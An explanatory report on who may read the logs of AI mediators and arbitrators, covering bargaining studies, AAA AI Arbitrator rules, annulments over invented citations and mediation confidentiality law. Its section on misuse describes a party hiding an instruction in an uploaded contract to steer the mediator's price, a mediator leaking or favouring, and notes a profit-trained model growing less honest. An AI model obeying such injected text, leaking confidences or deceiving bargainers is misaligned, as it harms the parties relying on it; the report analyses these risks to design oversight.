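# Who gets to see the logs when AI mediates between rival parties

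## What an AI mediator records, and who might read it

An AI mediator is an AI system that takes information from two or more parties with opposing interests and proposes, drafts or makes a decision for them. Lawyers call the process arbitration when the decision binds the parties, but both processes raise much the same questions about records, so this report uses "mediator" for both unless the difference matters. Like most server software, a mediator keeps a log, or record, of what it received, did and sent. The log is the best evidence available if the mediator cheats, but it also contains, in one place, the information each side most wants to keep from the other.

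Suppose a company called Aster is selling to another called Birch. Aster would accept as little as 4 million, and Birch would pay as much as 6 million. Each figure is a reservation price, the worst price a party would still accept, and neither company knows the other's. Any price between the two leaves both better off than no deal, with a total gain of 2 million to divide. Each company tells the AI mediator its limit in a private channel that the other does not see (human mediators call a private meeting with one party a caucus). The mediator then knows that a deal is possible, and it might propose 5 million.

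If Birch can read the log, it learns that Aster would accept 4 million, offers 4.05 million and refuses to move. Aster has no better alternative, so it accepts and gains 50,000 instead of the million it would have gained from an even split. The harm can also start before Birch reads the log. If Aster expects Birch to read it, Aster will tell the mediator that it needs 5.5 million. Birch, just as wary, will say it can pay no more than 5 million. The mediator then finds no overlap, and the two companies miss a deal worth a combined 2 million to them.

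AI bargainers that know the other side's limit do not always take most of the gain, although game theorists have long predicted that such a bargainer will. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five off-the-shelf models haggled over rice, soap and other groceries. One agent knew both limits, and the other knew only a range for its opponent's. The less informed agent did better with all five models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both parts and the buyer knew both limits, the seller got 68% of the gain, which in Aster's case would mean a price of about 5.36 million. The less informed agents opened with demands beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, while the informed ones made milder opening demands and conceded more.

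Building an access rule on that result would be rash, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small open model to maximise its profit, and it became a stronger and less honest bargainer. Birch's human negotiators would know how to use the 4 million figure without any training.

Letting both sides see both limits can help or hurt, depending on who is bargaining. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) scored bargains between AI agents with a formula that rewards an even split. For a seller with cost *c*, a buyer with value *v* and a price *p*, the score is 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)². It equals 1 when the two share the gain equally and 0 when they fail to agree. A price of 5 million scores 1 for Aster and Birch, and a price of 4.05 million scores about 0.1. In one condition the agents learned only whether a mutually profitable price existed, and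 in another they learned both exact limits. Grok 4.7's average score was 0.71 in the first condition and 0.17 in the second, while GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83. The paper also describes a third option, giving the exact figures only to a mediator.

### Why parties want such a mediator

Dyspute.ai, a New Hampshire firm, already sells an AI mediator named Adri for two-party disputes, mostly under $25,000, at a base price of $299. According to LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri v2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026), each party first answers Adri's questions in a chat and revises a summary, which then goes to the other side. Adri drafts a first settlement from both chats. The parties vote on it and can consider up to fifteen proposals in seven days. Each side sees how the other voted, but each party's reasons stay confidential between that party, Adri and any human mediator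 watching the case on a dashboard.

The first version of the product had no human in the process, and many testers told the company they would feel more comfortable with one. The company now sells mainly to professional mediators, who decide when to step in. In Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, the founder, Renee Jackson, explained that these overseers "can see literally everything", including the intake chats and the private feedback.

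The American Arbitration Association, a US body that administers private arbitration, offers an AI Arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the draft, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page. Both parties must agree to use the tool, which is partly why it had not produced an award by March 2026, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Dyspute.ai also has little evidence from live disputes, since Jackson described its pilots as only beginning to generate case data.

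The obvious attraction of AI mediation is its lower cost. According to *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), demand for mediation far exceeds what human mediators can supply, and Jackson writes that mediating a withheld deposit often costs more than the deposit. The arbitration association advertises savings of 35% or more. It attributed that figure to "early testing" in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, months before Quinn Emanuel found no awards.

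The other attraction is that a mediator can keep secrets. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, explain that negotiators keep quiet because both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the side that discloses risks exploitation. They had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In one group, after each pair struck a deal, a language model interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals, but added terms on payment, timing and transfer that the pairs had mostly left out. Average satisfaction was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 in a group without the interviews, though some of that difference may reflect the extra attention.

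Those people spoke to the model after they had agreed on the price, so a buyer could admit to an urgent deadline without the seller raising the price in response. Aster and Birch have to confide before they agree on a price, when a leak would do the most harm.

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute with a customer, played by an AI system, who believed the wrong basketball jersey had arrived. They argued over a refund, two hostile reviews and apologies. Beforehand, each seller divided 100 points among these issues to show what mattered most to them. Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a human one and 59 had none. The AI and human mediators could all see both sides' points.

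The AI mediator's messages calmed sellers, whose negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human mediators produced no significant drop. Another language model scored the emotions, and its anger ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters. The evidence on joint gains is weaker. The AI mediator seemed to do better than the human ones when the two sides cared about different issues and so had more to trade, but the effect on their combined points narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .056). The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. Disputes broke down 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

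The human mediators were untrained crowd workers, so the comparison is weak evidence about professionals. Every mediator in the experiment had access to private preferences, so the experiment also cannot show how much that access helps. The design does show what kind of information such a mediator holds. A customer who could read the seller's 100 points would know whether the seller cared more about the bad review than about the money and, if so, could demand a high price for removing it.

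Each party could instead send its own AI agent and let the agents work things out. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared that arrangement with a single agent serving everyone, using 77 scenarios across four settings where users compete for something scarce. The single agent produced better group outcomes in all four settings. When 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget, one Claude Opus 5 agent reached 64% of the best achievable result, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another reached 30%. At a merge queue, where programmers' changes wait for a slot in a software release, the figures were 92% and 81%. In a fully booked clinic, where facts about urgent patients arrived over several calls, the single agent succeeded 84.6% of the time and the team 70.2%. In group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one user's special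 request about twice as often as the team did.

Better instructions can close the gap. A few extra rules raised the Opus 5 clinic team to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios, above the single agent's 84.3%. The people in these tests were also sharing a budget or a calendar, and none had a reservation price to hide. Still, the results give parties a reason to prefer one shared agent, which puts everyone's information in one log. If Aster and Birch each sent an agent, Aster's 4 million would appear only in the log of Aster's own agent.

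### What the log contains

A full record of the Aster and Birch mediation would have six layers.

- The submissions are the documents, claims and formal offers that each company files, usually expecting the other to see them.
- The private channels hold the two limits, along with deadlines, fears and whatever else each company confided.
- The system instructions are the standing text that the operator gives the model before either party writes a word, and the log should store them with the exact model version. An instruction to go easy on repeat customers would sit in this layer.
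- The recorded reasoning is the text or scores the model produces on the way to an answer. Hale and Gratch's mediator had a small model rate, from one to ten, whether to step in after each message, and only a rating above seven prompted a larger model to write something. If such a mediator stayed silent whenever the buyer turned abusive, the ratings would be the place to look. Written reasoning can leave out what actually drove the answer, so it is evidence of a limited kind.
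- The messages sent to each side include every proposal and its timing. A log of what was sent does not settle what a model had read. In the group orders and bookings that Paliskara and colleagues ran with teams, the user's special request went to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of cases, but it was in front of the model at the moment of ordering in only 47 to 67%. A useful log therefore also stores what the mediator had in view at each step.
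- The access list names everyone who has opened any part of the record, and when. Without it, Aster could not tell whether Birch's offer of 4.05 million came from a lucky guess.

Aster and Birch might both want to read all this. The operator is the organisation that runs the mediator and controls its servers, so it can ordinarily read everything, regardless of its contract. A custodian is a neutral body that holds the record, or a key to it, and opens it only on conditions agreed beforehand. A court or regulator may demand the record after a complaint. Members of the public may also want some assurance, particularly where a government uses the mediator or one operator handles thousands of disputes. An access rule sets which of these readers may see which layer, when and on what condition.

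### Five kinds of misuse

The mediator may leak one side's secrets to the other, even without stating them outright. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for a single user, an agent selling a car fails if it answers "I can neither confirm nor deny" when the buyer asks about a minimum price. A mediator's proposals can also reveal secrets. If it suggests 4.1 million, Birch learns that Aster's limit is probably low.

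The mediator may favour one side. A price of 5.8 million is within both companies' limits, so it doesn't look improper on its own. Any bias would become apparent only if the mediator repeatedly proposed prices near 5.8 million when the seller was a regular client, or if somebody read the mediator's instructions.

Someone may alter the record. An operator facing a complaint could delete the message in which its system hinted at Aster's limit, or rewrite the instructions and backdate them to last month. Much of the technical work concerns this misuse because it can conceal all the others.

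A party may manipulate the mediator. Birch could upload a contract containing an instruction, invisible to human readers, for the model to propose 4.2 million. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Overstating one's limit is ordinary bargaining and hardly counts as manipulation.

The operator may also use what it learns for its own benefit. It now knows that Birch will pay 6 million, and the next company that wants to sell to Birch would pay to know this. Aster and Birch could both get a fair deal and never notice that the operator had used their information. LawNext reports that Dyspute.ai chose language models whose makers do not train on users' data, which addresses one version of the problem. The American Arbitration Association trained its AI Arbitrator on past construction awards. The association disclosed this use, which is nothing like exploiting confidential information,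 but it shows that records of disputes remain valuable long after the disputes end.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Three cryptographic tools come up in nearly every proposal for protecting a log.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can compute it, and changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint. If Aster holds the hash of yesterday's log and can compare it with the log itself, Aster can detect any edit the operator has made since. Nobody can run the calculation backwards from the hash to the data, but they can guess the data and check the guess. If a log entry contained only a price, Birch could hash every round figure from 1 million to 10 million and see which one matched.

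A digital signature shows who vouches for a piece of data. The operator holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. It signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. If the operator signs the mediator's proposal of 5 million, it cannot later claim that the figure was 4.5 million. The signature does not show that the proposal is fair or that its contents are true.

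A commitment fixes data without revealing them, and it solves the guessing problem. The mediator takes Aster's limit, adds a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the result. Birch can no longer test guesses, because it would have to guess the random number as well. If a dispute arises later, the mediator reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The operator cannot find a different limit that produces the published hash. The commitment must be published before the dispute to bind the operator, since one that the operator kept to itself proves very little.

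All three tools protect the log against later tampering, but Aster can't use them to check whether the mediator treated it fairly. That requires someone to read the log, or some kind of proof.

### Five answers

The five positions differ over who should be able to read the record. One gives both parties everything, on the theory that each will watch the mediator on its own behalf. A second keeps each side's disclosures from the other, so that only the mediator, and in practice its operator, has the full record. A third has a custodian hold the record under seal. In a fourth, the operator keeps the contents private but publishes cryptographic commitments and mathematical proofs that the mediator followed its rules. The fifth keeps no readable record and runs the mediator in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from reading its memory.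 The hardware then issues an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. Each position has variants, and the table gives the basic form.

| Position | What Aster and Birch see | What the operator sees | What others see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides read the record | Everything, including each other's private channel | Everything | Courts: whatever a party hands over. Public: nothing |
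| Each side's disclosures stay hidden from the other | Own submissions and private channel, shared documents, messages received | Everything | Courts: what they order the operator to produce. Public: nothing |
| A custodian holds the record | Own part; more only if the agreed conditions are met | Everything while the mediation runs; afterwards it depends on who holds the keys | Custodian: the parts it opens under the conditions. Public: nothing |
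| The operator publishes proofs | Own part, plus proofs about the rest | Everything | Public: commitments and proofs, no contents |
| Sealed hardware, no readable record | Own messages and the attestation | No contents, if the seal holds | Anyone given the attestation: which program ran |

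## The case for showing both sides the whole record

The argument for letting Aster and Birch both read everything is a long-established one from courts and arbitration. Whoever may lose a case must be able to answer anything that could decide it. Suppose Birch refuses to pay for a delivery and privately tells the arbitrator that half the goods arrived broken. Aster has photographs of the goods intact on Birch's loading dock, but doesn't send them because it never hears the accusation. Even a perfectly honest arbitrator would then base the decision on a mistake that Aster could easily have corrected.

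Lawyers call the principle *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side", and arbitration law turns it into fairly exact duties. Many countries base their arbitration statutes on the UNCITRAL Model Law, a United Nations template. Under Article 24(3), anything one party gives the arbitrators must also go to the other party, as must any expert report the arbitrators may rely on. The London Court of International Arbitration, which administers private arbitrations, forbids parties from initiating private contact with an arbitrator about the dispute unless they disclose it to the other side in writing. Section 33 of England's Arbitration Act 1996 requires arbitrators to give each party a reasonable opportunity to put its own case and deal with its opponent's.

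These duties also cover points that arbitrators come up with themselves. In 2019 the High Court in London set aside an award because it was based on a finding that nobody had put to the relevant witness. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, expects English courts to apply the same reasoning if an arbitrator relies on AI-invented precedents without letting the parties address them. The challenger would still have to show that the arbitrator might well have decided differently if the parties had had that chance. In France, an award is at risk of annulment if it depends on AI-generated arguments that the parties never had a chance to debate.

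The parties are also well placed to check an AI mediator's log, which is a practical reason to open it to them. Aster knows its own contracts and deliveries better than any outside auditor, and it will read the log closely because it has money at stake. It also doesn't have to trust anyone else to read the log for it.

Governments have accepted a similar rule for nuclear testing, where they trust each other very little. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 facilities around the world that detect or analyse traces of nuclear explosions, such as seismic waves and radioactive particles. The data go to a centre in Vienna, and Article IV gives every member state access to all of them. The centre analyses the signals, but under the treaty the members judge whether an event was a nuclear test. A government that doubts the centre's analysis can have its own seismologists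 redo the work. The treaty has never entered into force because it still lacks required ratifications from the United States, China and several other states, but the organisation preparing for it already shares the data with signatories.

The test ban is an easy case for openness, though. A seismometer records ground vibrations, while the log of a price mediation contains a figure that Aster typed in because it believed Birch would not see it. The treaty is less open where inspectors come close to secrets, and it lets a state cover up sensitive equipment during an on-site inspection.

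### What the parties can see in an AI-led arbitration

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, govern its AI Arbitrator. They are a good test of how far the principle applies when an AI system does the reading and drafting.

Both parties can see the evidence. The claimant files its documents and arguments, the respondent has ten business days to answer, and the claimant has ten more to reply. The AI Arbitrator and the human arbitrator may consider only what the parties put in these submissions, so anything a party tells either of them privately should not affect the decision. Rule R-6(g) also lets the parties review and comment on the system's summaries of their claims, evidence and legal authority before it drafts a decision, which human arbitrators seldom offer. If the system has misread a $40,000 invoice as $4,000, the party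 that sent the invoice can point out the error before then.

After that stage, the parties see very little until the award arrives. Under R-8, the AI's draft includes brief reasoning, and the human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it. The signed award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. A party can then ask the arbitrator to fix a typing or calculation error, but the arbitrator cannot reconsider the decision.

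A losing party would have good reason to ask for the draft. If the award matched it word for word and the arbitrator had opened it for only six minutes, the human review would look cursory. No rule covers whether a party may see the draft or the record of how the system processed the case. Under R-11, a party can pay for copies of case documents stored on the platform, but only those the association determines are neither privileged nor confidential. The association would also decide whether the draft counts as a case document, since R-1 makes it the sole interpreter of the rules. Under R-12(d), the parties promise not to call the arbitrator or any employee of the association to testify, so a losing party could not question them instead.

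R-3 raises more concern about misuse. It allows the association or the human arbitrator to "review or direct the AI as needed", and no rule requires them to tell the parties when they do. Only the log would show whether an instruction given in the middle of a case was innocent, such as a request to reread a blurred scan, or decided the outcome.

On 19 February the American Arbitration Association wrote that its workflows let both arbitrators and parties understand and evaluate the system's outputs. But on its web page about the tool, the association rules out showing the parties the draft, so "outputs" can only mean the summaries and the final award.

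Keeping the draft private has a respectable basis, since judges and arbitrators deliberate in secret and a losing party has no right to read the memo a clerk wrote for the judge. Whether an AI's draft should be disclosed therefore depends largely on whether it is more like a clerk's memo, which stays private, or an expert's report, which under the Model Law must go to both sides. The AI Arbitrator doesn't closely resemble either. Parties who choose this process consent to let it "make a preliminary decision in the case", which no clerk has the authority to do. That seems a stronger reason for disclosure than any that applies to a clerk's memo, although the human arbitrator can still discard the draft.

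### An award built on invented cases

Mayer Brown describes the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) as the first publicly reported annulment of an arbitral award over AI-generated reasoning. The side that lost the arbitration proved its case without any log.

The dispute concerned Centre de Santé Osman, a business providing residential care for adults in Montreal. It had signed agreements with a public health authority in 2019 but received its first client only in 2022, and it claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for the period in between. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under the agreements, Osman or the association that represented it, ARIHQ, then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one in August 2024. The parties chose an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot,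 from an agreed list of ten names. He heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim as too late a month later.

Jeanniot's award cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award in support of strict contractual deadlines. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers of the three court decisions were real but belonged to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service, SOQUIJ, confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist. The closest real decision involved a 30-day deadline set by the Labour Code, not by a contract as he had written. He had relied on no other authorities, and the remaining citations appeared only in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

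The health authority objected that the court needed to hear an expert before concluding that Jeanniot had used AI. Justice Martin Sheehan replied that a civil case requires proof only on a balance of probabilities, and that the missing legal authorities were enough to meet that standard. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, but added that a minor use of AI, or its use on a less important issue, might not justify annulment.

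Jeanniot gives a different account. According to Mayer Brown, he told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, he was careless with his citations but decided the case himself. Otherwise, software may have decided a claim worth more than a million dollars. A time-stamped log of his sessions with the tool would probably have settled the question by showing whether he gave it a finished draft or received one from it, but nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone asked for such a log.

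He might not have had to hand it over. Sheehan relied partly on an arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret, which in Quebec means not discussing an undecided case with outsiders. That duty counted against Jeanniot, but another arbitrator could invoke it to keep a log from the parties. The judgment also barely addresses the right to respond, because during the hearing Osman and ARIHQ withdrew their argument that Jeanniot had violated their right to be heard.

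If the citations had been real, the losing side would have had almost nothing to show. Jeanniot could have cited a suitable precedent, a 2012 decision in which the Quebec Court of Appeal upheld a clause requiring a contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days. Sheehan himself cited that decision when he rejected another of Osman and ARIHQ's arguments. If the AI tool had found it, Jeanniot could have relied on the tool as much, or far more, and every footnote would have checked out. Osman could not have attacked the reasoning either, because a Quebec court cannot review the merits of an award and must leave even a "legally tenuous" one in place. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asked how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without such glaring errors.

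John LaPaglia, who buys computer games, claimed that Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, had overcharged him. In January 2025 Michael Saydah, a human arbitrator at the American Arbitration Association, ruled against him and 22 other customers. In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia's lawyer, Morrow (2025), had to argue from indirect evidence that Saydah had outsourced his role to AI. The award included statements that appeared nowhere in the evidence, such as a claim that the children's game Roblox was benefiting from horror elements. During a break, Saydah had mentioned that he used ChatGPT to write an article for his aviation club, and that he wanted to finish the case before a trip to the Galápagos. The case had a 2,000-page transcript, and he issued the 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas and New Year. A law clerk also asked ChatGPT whether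 AI had written the award, and it answered that AI probably had.

Valve replied that the only evidence was a chatbot's opinion of one paragraph. It also pointed out that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel for AI-invented citations, as The Volokh Conspiracy recounts in *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025). Valve's summary left out the arbitrator's remarks and the unsourced facts, but these are weak evidence too, because a hurried human who partly remembered something about Roblox could have written the same award.

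In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition without deciding who was right, because LaPaglia had not shown that the dispute involved more than $75,000, as a federal case of this kind requires. He had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages. Valve reported that a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award.

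Osman and ARIHQ won because a losing party can prove on its own that a cited case was invented. If legal AI tools stop inventing cases, losing parties will no longer have that evidence, while arbitrators may rely on the tools more than ever. The Quebec result may also not be repeated elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubts that one invented citation would overturn an award in the United States, where courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

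Parties who use the AI Arbitrator are in an even harder position. The court annulled Osman's award because, in its view, the parties had chosen a human arbitrator and not got one. Arbitration Matters, in *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, expects very little room for annulment where the parties have agreed that AI will decide. The association's rules promise a human review, so a party could still complain that the review was a sham, but it would need the draft and the access list to prove it.

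### What arbitrators are supposed to disclose

Most current guidance is about telling the parties that an arbitrator uses AI. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) goes further than most. It encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using an AI tool, and not to use it if the parties disagree. It includes a model order for uses that could, for example, influence the award or breach confidentiality. Under that order, the arbitrators give written notice of the tool and its intended use. The parties have 14 days to comment, and either can request a hearing. If the arbitrators don't issue a written decision within 14 days of the hearing, they may not use the tool.

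None of this gives the parties the AI's output. Ciarb's model agreement lets the arbitrators require a party to disclose the prompts it used, so that they can reproduce and evaluate what its AI tool produced, but it gives the parties no matching right to the arbitrators' prompts.

Later texts follow the same pattern. The American Arbitration Association's guidance asks arbitrators to disclose the tools they use, according to Bloomberg Government. A California bill, SB 574, would bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. It would also require them to warn the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record and, as far as practical, to let them comment, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee in early 2026. That comes close to the old right to respond, but it would not cover an AI's summary of the parties' own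 evidence. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the American Arbitration Association as an opponent of the bill. *SB 574 Advances*, by Farella Braun + Martel, reports that the bill later went to the governor.

Practitioners disagree about whether disclosure should be compulsory. At a Singapore panel in August 2026, Michele Sonen of the legal research company Jus Mundi said that arbitrators should disclose their use of AI, but she was wary of institutions making disclosure mandatory. *AI in arbitration and its effect on juniors in law firms* (Saluja and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Alexander Fenner, a lawyer at Boeing, saw little benefit in arbitrators using AI without telling the parties. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI, partly for their own protection. Arbitrators who follow this advice will have a record, but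 none of these texts entitles the losing party to read it.

### A log that every party can inspect

One recent proposal gives the parties that right. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) imagines buildings where AI agents bargain on behalf of owners, tenants and energy companies. Every agent, whoever built it, must follow a "constitution", a set of machine-readable rules that are harder to amend than ordinary ones. A separate program called the verifier checks each proposed action against these rules before any equipment moves.

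In his worked example, the electricity grid's agent offers to pay an office building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts for two hours on a summer afternoon. The building operator's agent offers to cut 150 kilowatts by cooling the offices less. The verifier predicts that the top floor would reach 27.5 degrees, adds a safety margin of 1.2 degrees, and refuses because the total exceeds the constitution's limit of 28. The operator's agent then proposes to cool the building in advance and cut only 120 kilowatts. This brings the total to 27.9 degrees, and the verifier accepts the plan 47 seconds after the original request. An append-only log, whose entries cannot be changed, stores the request, both proposals, the tenants' consent, the reasons for the refusal, the verifier's model version and margin, and the temperatures that followed. The log is "inspectable by every bound party".

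The reason for opening this log is much the same as for sharing evidence in arbitration. A faulty sensor might inflate the verifier's margin, causing the verifier to refuse safe plans. Nobody can measure what a refused plan would have done, so the operator needs to see the margin and the verifier's past errors to contest the refusal. Ghoroghi would let the operator appeal to human adjudicators with those records as evidence.

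He also sees two drawbacks. First, agents that know the exact margin can submit plans just inside it, so he suggests limiting how often they may resubmit and publishing the rule for setting the margin instead of a fixed number. Second, and directly relevant to Aster and Birch, records of offers and refusals reveal what each party privately values. For this reason, Ghoroghi recommends giving different readers different levels of access to the research data his programme would collect. The log he would open to everyone has the same problem. The grid company would learn from it that the operator had first offered 150 kilowatts and that the tenants would accept an extra degree of warmth for a payment. After a summer of such entries, the company could make a good guess at how little it needed to pay.

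### Trade secrets and bargaining limits

The main objection to full openness is that it gives each side information the other needs to keep private. In the dispute over the delivery, Aster might have to prove its costs with a supplier's confidential price list. In the price negotiation, it would have to show Birch the 4 million figure. The operator also has secrets, since companies that build AI systems often treat their workings as trade secrets. The Quebec Superior Court listed these companies' unwillingness to explain their algorithms among the risks of using AI in legal decisions.

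Supporters of openness usually answer that both sides can get the log with the secrets blacked out. That works well for the price list, because the arbitrator's decision may depend on one line, which Birch can contest without seeing the rest. It works badly for a bargaining limit. If the mediator's reasoning reads "Aster will accept [blacked out], so propose 4.1 million", Birch can guess the missing figure. But if the whole passage is blacked out, Birch can't check whether the mediator was fair to it. An operator that chose what to black out could also hide its own misconduct, so the parties would probably want a neutral expert to choose instead.

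A better reply is to show the full log only to outside lawyers. American courts often do this in patent and trade secret cases, where a party's outside counsel may read the other side's confidential documents but may not describe them to the client. The courts commonly refuse access to lawyers who help the client make competitive decisions, since they could hardly ignore what they had read. The same difficulty would arise if Birch's lawyer read Aster's limit during the negotiation. If Birch asked her whether 5 million was a good price, she could not answer honestly without drawing on a figure she had promised to keep secret. Birch would need one lawyer to negotiate and another to inspect the log, or its lawyer would have to wait until the deal had closed to read it. Two companies with 2 million at stake might pay for the extra lawyers, but a landlord and a tenant who have paid $299 for an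 AI mediator to settle a quarrel over a deposit will not.

Whether Aster and Birch should both read the whole log therefore depends on what the AI is doing for them. If it decides who pays for the damaged delivery, the case for openness is strong. The decision binds both companies, either may lose because of a claim it could have rebutted had it seen it, and the evidence mostly concerns events both know about. They should see each other's submissions, the system instructions, the AI's summaries and, more controversially, its draft decision. Trade secrets could go to outside lawyers instead of the rival company.

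If the AI mediates the price, showing both companies the whole record would defeat the purpose of confiding in it. Aster also has much less need for the right to respond, because it can turn down any proposal it dislikes. But it still needs to catch mistakes. If the mediator has wrongly recorded Aster's limit as 3 million, it may keep proposing prices that Aster refuses, and neither company will know why. A check like the one in R-6(g) would solve this without exposing anything to Birch, provided each company saw only the summary of its own side. Both could also read the system instructions and the access list, as long as the operator kept the companies' limits out of them.

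## The case for hiding each side's disclosures from the other

Arbitrators must share everything they receive with both parties, but mediation rules let each party confide in the mediator. Under the rules of WIPO (2021), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the mediator may meet each party alone and may not pass on what that party says without its express permission. A party can also send documents "for consideration by the mediator only". The rules of the SCC (2025) in Stockholm and the AIAC (2026) in Kuala Lumpur impose much the same duty of confidentiality. An arbitrator who took evidence this way would risk having the award annulled, but a mediator cannot impose an outcome, and a party that dislikes a proposal can walk away.

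The same tradition also limits record-keeping. WIPO bans recordings of any meeting with the mediator. When the mediation ends, everyone must return the other side's documents and destroy their notes of those meetings, unless the parties agree otherwise. CIArb's *Confidentiality in Mediation* (2007) is a little looser, letting the mediator keep papers securely until they are no longer needed for the mediation. An AI mediator can hardly obey a ban on recording, because a typed conversation with it is already a recording, but its operator could delete the logs of private conversations at the end.

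### Protection in court

Destroying the notes does not stop a court from calling the mediator as a witness, so many legislatures have created a privilege, a right to keep evidence out of legal proceedings. About a dozen American states have adopted the Uniform Mediation Act, a model statute from 2001. The Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Uniform Mediation Act* lets a party refuse to disclose anything said in the mediation and prevent anyone else from disclosing it. Mediators have a privilege over their own statements, according to the commissioners' summary in *Coming to Your State Soon*. In Illinois and other states with the Act, a mediator generally may not send an assessment of the case to the judge who may decide it.

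The drafters argue in a note printed with the bill in the Maine Legislature that people speak frankly only if they know nobody will later use their words against them in court. They also cite a 1980 federal case, *NLRB v. Macaluso*, in which the court excused a mediator from testifying because mediators who give evidence for one side no longer look impartial to later parties. The drafters support their claim about frankness with legal commentary and offer no measurements.

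The privilege has exceptions. In Utah, it does not cover a signed settlement, a session open to the public, a threat of violence, the use of mediation to plan or conceal a crime, or evidence for or against a claim of misconduct by the mediator. Under the Illinois (2014) text, a party that harms another by revealing part of what was said cannot use the privilege to block a reply. The drafters thought such exceptions need not make people much less candid, since those who know the limits can adjust. For example, a party that could never prove in court that the other had lied during mediation can ask for corroboration before relying on what it hears.

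The misconduct exception matters most for an AI mediator's log. If Aster accused a human mediator of leaking its 4 million limit to Birch, the privilege would not keep the private conversations out of that case. But the Act defines a mediator as "an individual who conducts a mediation", and American statutes usually use "individual" to mean a human being. The privilege and its exceptions may therefore not apply to a mediation run entirely by software. A professional who supervises Dyspute.ai's AI mediator, Adri, and steps in when needed has a better claim to the Act's protection.

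European law protects fewer people. Article 7 of the EU (2008) Mediation Directive requires member states to ensure that courts and arbitrators in civil and commercial cases cannot compel mediators, or those who help administer a mediation, to testify about it. The parties can agree to waive this protection, and courts can override it for compelling reasons of public policy, such as protecting a child or preventing physical or psychological harm, or when someone needs the settlement's contents to enforce it. Member states can adopt stricter rules, and Morek (2013), in *Nihil silentio utilius*, notes that the minimum may not be enough.

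Article 7 doesn't cover the parties' own testimony and has no specific exception for a claim against the mediator. An AI mediator's operator could reasonably argue that it helps administer the mediation and so need not testify. It is less clear that the same argument would protect a log on its servers.

### What the guidance says about AI tools

Most current guidance assumes a human mediator who uses AI as an assistant. The International Bar Association's *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025) suggest uses, describe safeguards and supply a sample statement for telling the parties about AI. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*, recent texts on AI in dispute resolution agree that confidentiality needs particular care and that humans must stay in charge, but differ on exactly what mediators should disclose.

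The Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering for Mediators* (2026) is more specific about caucuses. It tells mediators not to put private admissions or settlement positions into any AI tool without "a clear, audited enterprise arrangement and party consent", and to start a new chat for each case so that nothing carries over. It also suggests they consider whether they would be comfortable explaining to both parties exactly what went into the tool, and why. Microsoft, which sells enterprise AI tools, shares the copyright in the guide.

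*AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, rates live transcription as high risk. It recommends transcribing only with the participants' informed consent and clear limits on who can see the transcript and how long it is kept.

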